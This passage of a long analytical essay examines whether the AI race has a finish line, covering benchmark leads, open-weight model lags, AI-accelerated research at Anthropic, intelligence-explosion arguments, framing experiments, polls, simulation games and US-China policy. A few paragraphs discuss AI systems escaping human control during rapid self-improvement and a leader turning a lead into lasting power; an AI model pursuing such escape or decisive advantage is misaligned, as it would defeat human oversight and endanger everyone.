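The lead has also changed quickly. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind passed OpenAI for the highest score on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI regained the lead sixteen days later. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

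Even when an AI milestone has a number attached, informed people can disagree about whether it has been reached. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

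AI does not improve evenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of progress had sped up, with reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) improving two to three times as fast as others. The fourth measure, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three faster measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. A lab's models can be well past human level in one of these subjects and ordinary in another, so when they reach "general" intelligence depends on which skills count.

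There could still be a finish line further on. Someone who expects superintelligence to be the decisive point can accept that every earlier milestone passed without a winner. How long leads last is better evidence than the lack of a winner so far.

### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of catching up compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The comparison is also a rough guide to China's position, because the strongest open-weight model is Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score and finds the first day a public closed model reached it. Epoch AI averages the same kind of gap over several months, and Mozilla fits trends to METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind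 on cyber* estimates the gap in hacking skills separately. So does the British government's AI institute, whose result is reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Estimate | Skill | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo (US), 3 December 2026 | General | 177 days |
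| Epoch AI, average from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| British AI institute, August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |

These lags are short, but they are not shrinking to zero. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended a trend line on one popular index and found that the gap would close on 3 December. Dborin did not believe this, because the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the best open model was three months behind on Raschka's measure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Followers reach each level a few months late, then fall back when the leaders release something new. Kimi K3.1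 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grew by one day each day after that.

The estimates have errors in both directions. Labs may reach a score privately long before they sell the model, so the true lead could be longer. But the figures leave out Chinese models with unreleased weights, and one of those could be closer to the frontier. Benchmarks may also make trailing models look better than they are. According to Cloutier and colleagues, nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that caused a stir in January 2025, for economically valuable work. But they say the 2026 models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion.

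### Who needs the best model

The value of a few months' lead depends on how a model is used. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, told Sweet (2026), in *Who’ll win AI race?*, that there is no finish line and so "no such thing as winning the race". He compared frontier labs to firms building a car that goes 300 miles an hour, then 400, then 500. Racing drivers will pay for the extra speed, but a car that goes 100 is fast enough for everyone else. The market for the best model may therefore shrink as models improve. Mozilla's figures are consistent with this, since either an open or a closed model is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours.

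Furman also sees less reason for one company to keep the market than in earlier internet businesses. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas a ChatGPT user loses nothing if a colleague prefers Claude, and switching is easy so far. He expects China and America to learn from each other's advances and copy them. *There Is No A.I. "Race"*, a New Yorker essay by Chang Che (2026), similarly argues from history that the first to innovate "is rarely the one who wins". That is a good reason to doubt that inventing AGI first would secure its economic gains, which depend on who puts it to use. It is a weaker reason if AGI might improve itself, because no earlier technology did.

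Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where he thinks the second-best system may not work. Hacking is also one of the skills in which open models are furthest behind. So the case for caring about who is first is strongest in national security, and a government could reasonably worry about a six-month lag that would not matter to a bank or a hospital. Even there, the argument is for staying at the front continuously rather than for reaching a point at which the contest ends.

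### Could a small lead compound?

The serious argument for a finish line rests on self-improving AI, the exception that Scott Alexander allowed. AI now helps build AI, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that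 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, because it might speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently thinks know-how alone would help its rivals narrow the gap.

Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling researchers' labour. Capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Efficiency in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, which brings her guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.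 In Cotra's naive extrapolation, faster progress speeds up further progress, leading to superintelligence within a year.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI assistants then because they were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and their speedup may just be the result of the same technique arriving later. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders can't settle the matter. But OpenAI sped up first and dominated the frontier for a while, and Anthropic still overtook it, which is evidence against a compounding lead.

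On 24 November METR published a second analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which looked more dramatic. It fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss figures that OpenAI had just released for 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent a year after it.

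A sevenfold change in loss does not necessarily mean a sevenfold change in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and developers reward success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and cautioned that loss leaves this stage out. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall.

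The steep line may also reflect a recovery from slow progress in pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models became much more capable. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research and spare computing power at once. If so, the pace should fall again once that backlog is used up. The sudden bend may also be partly an artefact, since OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. The data cover only OpenAI, so they show that it is moving faster than it used to, but not whether it is pulling ahead of other companies.

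Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the evidence from Anthropic makes an intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI improving AI) more likely. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The first stage looks much stronger than he had expected. The second could still fail, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps, but it is consistent with the milder view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. He concludes that it "could still go either way".

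Even if the loop works and AI speeds up AI research, that would not by itself make a lead last longer. If two labs improve along the same path, with one three months behind, and AI makes both five times as fast, the follower still reaches everything three months late, but the gap now represents five times as much progress. The delay grows only if the follower gets less out of the same AI, perhaps because it has fewer chips, and it shrinks if the follower can copy the leader.

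Faster progress makes a short lead more valuable without making it permanent. Rivals have caught up within months in the past, but a lead that short could still be decisive, because a few months of much faster progress could be worth more than several years at the old pace. Whether it is decisive depends on whether the leader could do something irreversible in that time.

### What winning would bring

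Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI progress has a finish line. They suggest that those who favour racing imagine a capability level that dominates the level just below it. But to dominate, a leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. In the example above, a gap of fifteen steps would require a fifteenfold speed-up lasting at least three months, well beyond the cap Davidson considers plausible. The steps are arbitrary, so this only illustrates how much the answer depends on the peak speed.

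They also question how fast a lead in software could become military power. Military strength depends on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has advanced too slowly to mass-produce them at short notice. The leader would also have to undermine a nuclear power's deterrent to dominate it. Meanwhile, followers could train their own models on the leader's outputs or steal the model itself. AI companies generally stand at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where the top level can stop the best-resourced state attackers. A government that expected subjugation could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

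An intelligence explosion is the best answer to most of these points. A stolen model would quickly go out of date if the original improved every week. Rivals can train on a leader's outputs only while the leader sells access to its best model. The leading labs mostly did so in the years when rivals kept catching up, but a lab could instead keep its strongest system for its own research. Its AI might also find faster ways to build weapons, or to defend against theft and sabotage. Attacks on data centres are not a reassuring safeguard, since governments would launch them because they believed in the finish line.

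Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a system that nobody controls gives nobody a decisive advantage. This lowers the value of winning, perhaps by a lot, but it does not remove the threshold. A leader that keeps control still gains the advantage, and losing control may end the contest for everyone. Their reply is a reason not to race, but it does not settle whether the race has an end.

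Their payoff table also proves less than they suggest. After these arguments, they cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly correct, but if the rival races, racing is still worth 1 and holding back is worth 0, so racing is never worse and sometimes better. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. The conclusion holds only if restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race, as they also claim, or if racing alone is worth less than 3.

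The evidence is clearest for ordinary commerce, where coming second is still valuable because rivals follow within months, customers can switch, and most work does not need the best model. The enmity *e* in the Armstrong model should therefore be well below 1 there. A security planner has better grounds for a high value, because the best system has an advantage in hacking and AI is speeding up AI research at one leading lab at least. But a value close to 1 assumes that the speed-up continues, that the leader keeps control of it, and that the leader can turn a lead of months into lasting power before others respond. There is some evidence for the first assumption, but the other two are conjecture.

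## Experiments, simulation games and opinion surveys

Researchers have staged small races with real players, renamed games without changing the payoffs, and asked voters how much it matters to beat China. Many of these studies held the race framing constant, so they show how people behave in a race but not whether calling it a race makes a difference. A smaller group of studies changed only the wording.

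### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online to play rival companies in a technological race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Games lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a little each round, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe (2.4 units versus 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 versus 0.6 against an Unsafe one).

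Only winners, including players who tied, risked losing their earnings. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time lost everything with a probability of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it half the time ran half that risk. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each, nine from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 61 units each in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. When the risk is 90 per cent, both players do much better if they always choose Safe, but this arrangement is fragile because a player who chooses Unsafe even once wins the whole prize if the other never does.

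Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that each player's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, would affect the choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent. The increase may not be an effect of the lower risk, because 69 per cent of the added group were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, and the increase was not significant in regressions that allowed for such differences.

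Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the strongest was imitation. In their fullest regression, among players whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.84 times as high if the rival had played Unsafe rather than Safe in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, standard error 0.192; 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio 1.26 to 2.67). A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a rival's Safe move would therefore choose it about 65 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one.

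The preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, gives a smaller coefficient of 0.282 (an odds ratio of 1.33) that just misses significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore come from pairs in which both players took risks throughout, rather than from one player reacting to the other. The researchers warn against reading it as cause and effect.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, and players further ahead took more risks. In a simpler regression that estimates a single effect of race position across all situations, that effect is not significant.

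The experiment cannot show what race framing does, because all the players read the same instructions, which described a "technological race" for "technological supremacy" and never mentioned AI. It comes closer to testing payoffs, since the finish line and the prize were real. It gives the incentive reply some support, because a contest with a big prize for first place produced plenty of risk-taking without any talk of AGI. But the players did not follow the payoffs closely. They behaved the same in the 60 per cent group as in the 90 per cent group, even though mutual recklessness was worth four times as much in the 60 per cent group. The experiment also leaves out people's biggest worry about an AI race, that one competitor's risks could harm others, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks.

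### The same game under another name

To test the framing, one would have a second group play the same game without the talk of a race. Psychologists and economists have made similar comparisons with simpler games. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) told some players of a prisoner's dilemma that it was the Wall Street Game and others that it was the Community Game, with identical payoffs. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name, according to a review of such experiments in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023). In an earlier version, reported by Samuels and Ross in 1993, Community players cooperated more than twice as often as Wall Street players.

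The 2004 study included one experiment with American students and another with Israeli pilots and their instructors. People also predicted the players' choices from their reputations. These forecasters could not tell cooperators from defectors, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name.

Later researchers have mostly found smaller effects, and some have found none. Several used a public goods game, in which each group member decides how much of an allowance to put into a common pot, which the experimenter then multiplies and shares out equally. The table gives the difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between the first name and the second in six of the experiments that Bernold and colleagues list.

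| Names compared | Year | Game | Participants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community, Wall Street | 2004 | Prisoner's dilemma | 48 | +34.6 |
| Community, Stock Market | 2012 | Prisoner's dilemma | 448 | +18.5 |
| Community, Banker | 2015 | Prisoner's dilemma | 52 | −8.9 |
| Community, Stock Exchange | 2020 | Prisoner's dilemma | 204 | +10.7 |
| Community, Stock Exchange | 2009 | Public goods | 93 | −0.5 |
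| Teamwork, Paying Taxes | 2014 | Public goods | 528 | +8.7 |

The famous 2004 experiment had the largest effect and the smallest sample. Weighting the four prisoner's dilemma experiments by their number of participants gives an average effect of about 16 points. The average is rough because some of the games had several rounds and others only one, but it suggests that names matter in two-player games and that their effect is about half what the 2004 result implies.

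None of these names describes a race. The nearest test of competitive language comes from Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does "clean" really mean?*, who had 809 Americans play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma for a few cents. Some players read a neutral description. Others read that they were on a team with the other player, or that the two of them were competing to set prices in a market. (A fourth description, about protecting each other from losses, had mixed effects.) Engel and Rand also used two sets of payoffs. In the generous version, cooperating gave the other player 2.5 times what it cost, and in the stingy version only 1.25 times. Their regression implies these rates of cooperation:

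| Description | Generous payoffs | Stingy payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74% | 54% |
| On a team | 73% | 48% |
| Competing in a market | 57% | 39% |

Describing the game as a competition cut cooperation by 17 points with the generous payoffs and by 15 with the stingy ones. Under the neutral description, halving the return on cooperation cut cooperation by 21 points. In a one-off game for pennies, the description therefore mattered almost as much as a large change in the payoffs, which is more than one would expect from the incentive reply. The result is hard to apply to AI, partly because Engel and Rand changed the whole account of the situation and not just its name. The players also had little reason to think hard about a few cents, whereas a board deciding how to spend billions has every reason to look past the description.

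The neutral groups are the most relevant to the proposal to drop the term AGI, because removing a competitive word leaves a neutral description, not a friendly one. In Engel and Rand's data, that would be enough to avoid the drop in cooperation. Players treated the neutral game much like the team game, whereas talk of competition lowered cooperation with both sets of payoffs.

Bernold and colleagues' own experiment suggests the opposite. They had 188 people in Zurich play a public goods game under one of four names: Community, Wall Street, Environment or the neutral Game. In a single round, the names made no significant difference to how much people gave. Over ten rounds, players gave an average of 11.2 of their 20 points under the Community name, 8.3 under the neutral name and 7.4 under the Wall Street name. The Community name raised contributions, but the difference between Wall Street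 and neutral was not significant, so removing the Wall Street label would have achieved little.

### Why names work

A game's name could make people want to cooperate, or it could change what they expect the other player to do. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues, who ran the large 2012 experiment in the table, tried to separate the two. If the Community name made people want to cooperate, it should still work when there is no doubt about the other player's choice. In some pairs, the second player saw the first player's move before choosing, and in others only one player had a choice. The effect of the name disappeared in both cases. Bernold and colleagues cite this as evidence that names work by changing expectations.

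Eriksson and Strimling found a similar pattern in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* (2014), the source of the Teamwork and Paying Taxes comparison. They first asked people to imagine playing. People said they would put 57 of 100 units into the pot in the Teamwork Game and 41 in the Paying Taxes Game, and they also expected most people to give more in the Teamwork Game. Those who made the same guess about others said they would give much the same amount whatever the game was called. With real payments, the difference between the games shrank to the 8.7 points in the table and was not statistically significant.

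The expectations a name creates depend on the audience. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports an experiment in which people contributed more in the Wall Street Game than in the Community Game, the reverse of the usual result. The difference disappeared once the researchers took account of what each player expected from the others. Eriksson and Strimling describe another case, in which a "community" label raised contributions in Switzerland but lowered them in Germany, probably because the German word *Gemeinschaft* has pleasant historical associations in Switzerland and unpleasant ones in Germany. The term AGI could likewise make one official think of a weapon and another of better office software.

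Expectations may not fully explain the effect. In Zurich, first-round guesses about other players hardly differed between the names, and the gap in contributions appeared only in later rounds. It came mainly from people classed as generous based on their earlier choices, who kept giving under the Community name but whose contributions fell by half under the Wall Street name. In *Playing a different game*, Columbus, Münich and Gerpott propose that a name may also affect how much people think their interests conflict, a mechanism closer to race framing.

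If names affect behavior mostly by changing what players expect of each other, they should matter most in the region of Fudenberg and Koh's model where both racing and pacing are stable. The effect of names vanishes when players take turns, which also suggests that race talk does more harm between rivals who cannot see each other's work. A laboratory that could verify its competitor's pace would have less need to guess it from speeches.

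These experiments cannot, however, test the critics' main charge, which is that the word "AGI" inflates people's estimates of what reaching it first is worth. Nobody knows that value, whereas the players in these experiments know the exact payoffs, so a name can change only what they expect of each other.

People can also supply their own frame when a word is removed. When Eriksson and Strimling gave the game no name, 61 per cent of participants said it reminded them of teamwork, and those people gave more than the rest (56 units compared with 45). An official who already thinks of AI as a contest may still do so when a briefing paper says "advanced AI" instead of "AGI".

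### Messages about an arms race

A survey experiment by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, brings the question closer to AI. All their American respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and similar systems. One group then went straight to the questions. The others first read one of three short news articles:

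- a nationalist article, which quoted a senior National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
- an article on the risks of an arms race, which quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could make a catastrophic war more likely;
- an article on common humanity, which gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

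Respondents then gave their views on two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. People weakly agreed with both, and their answers to one hardly predicted their answers to the other (correlation −0.05).

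Only the article on the risks of an arms race changed opinions much, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. This modestly supports the critics, since it shows that a paragraph of text can reduce support for racing. But the result needs replication, because the experiment tested the effects of three articles on two statements, and chance alone would make at least one of those six effects look significant about a quarter of the time. The Hawking article also gave much the same warning without having the same effect, which is odd.

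The more serious limit is that every participant had already read a prompt about an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured what a further message adds once people have accepted, or at least just been told, that a race is on. The nationalist article may have failed because people do not respond to such appeals, or because the opening prompt had already persuaded everyone who could be persuaded. Only a comparison group that read no prompt could have shown which explanation was right.

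The prompt was about military systems, and the experiment did not vary the word AGI. A test that separates the effect of the word from the effect of the belief would need at least four groups. Each group would read one of two terms ("AGI" or "AI that can do most office work") and one of two statements (that rivals usually catch up within months, or that the first to arrive will stay ahead for good). All respondents would then decide how much safety testing to give up for speed.

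### What voters endorse when leading has a price

Polls seem to show that the American public wants to win the AI race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans conducted that spring. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how important it is for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI. 37 per cent chose 10, and 72 per cent chose 6 or more. The figures for concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical. RAND asked whether the public shares the White House's view that AI is a contest the country must win, and called the answer "a resounding yes".

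That reads too much into the numbers. The questions did not mention any trade-offs, and without them few people will call leadership in an important technology unimportant. Someone can also value leadership highly, as most countries do in several industries at once, without thinking there is a race to win.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) used answer options in words instead of numbers. In June 2026, 43 per cent of 3,488 adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI. Another 34 per cent said it was somewhat important, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not important at all. The drop from RAND's 72 per cent to Pew's 43 per cent does not show that opinion changed, because each figure depends on which answers the pollster counted. RAND could have reported only the 37 per cent who gave the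 top score, and Pew could have added the "somewhat" answers and reported 77 per cent.

Pew also asked which country was ahead in AI. 36 per cent of respondents said China, 12 per cent said the United States and a third were unsure, even though the strongest public models are American. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say that China is ahead (43 per cent compared with 30), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34 per cent compared with 54). Women and men differ in the same way. Group averages are weak evidence about individuals, but these give no sign that fear of being behind is what makes the public want to race.

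The answers change when keeping the lead in AI requires a trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research in April 2026. When voters had to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if this might give China the lead. Campaigners on either side could accurately quote the firm's survey from a year earlier. It found majorities both for keeping America's lead and slowing China down, and for having stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive.

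Swartz concludes that most voters put safety first when they have to choose. That is fair for the question they answered, but it asked about a possible loss of the lead, which is much less serious than the lasting domination feared by people who believe the race has a finish line. A question that mentioned domination might well get a different answer. Some voters may also have thought they were giving up nothing because they believed China was already ahead.

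The options on offer matter as much as the costs. The think tank behind AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which favours stronger safety rules, had 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies in June 2026. Support for the same policy changed sharply with the alternative:

| Policy | Alternative | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI systems more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
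| Ban on AI systems more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban on a local data centre | Data centre under no AI-specific rules | 57% |
| Ban on a local data centre | Data centre with safeguards | 38% |

These answers are consistent, because someone who ranks safeguards first, a ban second and no rules last will support the ban in one pair and reject it in the other. But an organisation could quote the 63 per cent to argue that the public would stop the race, or the 21 per cent to argue that the public rejects a halt. Mandatory standards won whenever they were offered, which puts most voters somewhere between racing without rules and stopping. The poll does not show how they would choose if the standards slowed American companies but not Chinese ones.

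These polls measure whether the public would accept a race. They are weak evidence about what causes one, because voters do not decide how fast frontier labs develop AI, and none of the polls compared people who had heard talk of a race with people who had not.

### Crises around a table

Simulation games put players in the position of the people who set the pace of AI development. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, as they try to develop "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Its data are the recollections of the three lead facilitators, who also co-wrote the paper, gathered by an outside specialist in structured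 interviews.

The facilitators recall that a race usually develops between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Theft of AI models or the methods behind them was one of the most common events in the games. Companies tend to side with their own country. Agreements to slow down usually need a government to impose them, and even then players often deceive each other and struggle to build trust.

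The facilitators report that teams often reach radically transformative AI at about the same time, which they describe as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Yet races also often end with the losing bloc taking military action to stop the winner from using its system. So the players frequently act as though one side is about to win for good, even though the game often has no single winner. If real governments behaved like this, the belief in a decisive lead would do great damage whether or not such a lead was possible.

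The games may give only limited support for that fear. The designers built the game around conditions that resemble a race, so it is close to an assumption that players will race. The rules also determine how fast capabilities grow and how easy theft is, and therefore how often teams arrive together. Dramatic endings are easier to remember than dull ones, and the results are described with words such as "often" and "usually" instead of counts. The players also don't face an election or bankruptcy afterwards.

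The facilitators' impressions can still show that a sequence of events is possible and reveal moves that an analyst at a desk would miss, but they cannot show how likely either is. They may be better evidence about the facilitators, who say that running the games has made them more worried about a race, and about direct military conflict in particular. Running the games has evidently also made them more willing to accept China "winning" if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states.

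In Intelligence Rising, players race each other even though the goal is called "radically transformative AI" instead of AGI. That goal is still a threshold, which fits the view that the threshold matters more than the term.

RAND's exercises do use the term AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants advise the American president in a meeting chaired by a simulated national security adviser. They first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

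All the participants heard the same word in the same briefing, but they disagreed about what to do. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about safety preferred to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with China. This is the most direct evidence here for separating belief from vocabulary, since recommendations varied with belief even though everyone heard the same vocabulary.

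The word still caused problems, though. Participants' sense of how much time they had depended on how each defined AGI. A company could trigger a national security meeting by announcing that it had reached a threshold it had defined itself, and attendees then had to work out whether the claim was true and whether it mattered. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a lasting first-mover advantage. They would have had a better start with a briefing that listed what the system could do and how far behind the nearest rival was.

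Predd and colleagues report what participants argued, but they did not randomly assign participants' beliefs. Someone who already favours a hard line on China may be more willing to believe in a decisive first-mover advantage, which would make the belief partly an excuse for the policy. RAND could test this by running the scenario with two versions of the intelligence report, one in which rivals have always caught up within months and one in which the leader is pulling away.

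## How the race with China entered American policy

In RAND's exercise, the players learned of a Chinese crash programme for AGI from an invented intelligence report. Sam Altman told real intelligence officials a similar story in 2017, saying that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it. One official eventually concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". So AGI was part of the China argument early on, at least in private, although in public people argued from a much broader rivalry.

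### Rivalry before AGI

In July 2017, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. American defence circles reacted quickly. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Their argument rested on general rivalry between the two countries. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, connects such talk to a wider revival of comparisons between China today and the Soviet Union.

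Technology companies soon began citing competition with China to oppose regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). By April 2023, this rhetoric had grown from an occasional talking point into an established position against antitrust and privacy rules, according to *US-China AI Race* (AI Now Institute, 2023).

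In its 2021 report, the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned that without action the United States would "likely lose its leadership position in AI to China in the next decade", as quoted by Responsible Statecraft. The commission wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The warning was again about general rivalry. It does not depend on either country being able to win permanently, since a country that loses the lead over ten years can presumably regain it.

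Some people also already believed, without relying on AGI, that the AI race would have a permanent winner. Abiri cites a 2018 report from the think tank CNAS for the claim that whoever first takes the lead in AI gains compounding advantages that nobody else can overcome.

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Transformer attributes this partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly describes officials who worried at first about anyone misusing advanced AI, then increasingly about China reaching AGI first. Some of the evidence comes from officials' backgrounds. WIRED traced the controls to several officials who had overlapped at a Georgetown University think tank and the White House science office, including Jason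 Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford.

A person's career is weak evidence of a motive, though, and the timing doesn't fit well with AGI as the motive. Transformer also reports that key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. The 2021 commission had already asked for controls on chipmaking equipment for reasons that didn't depend on AGI. Concern about AGI and rivalry with China probably both contributed to the October 2022 controls, but rivalry alone could have led to the same decision.

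The idea of AGI more plausibly influenced what followed. Over the next two years, three ideas spread among policymakers: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In January 2025, Axios reported that Biden's senior officials had privately described every move as calculated to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". It is unclear from that phrase whether they meant AGI or AI in general.

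### AGI takes over the argument

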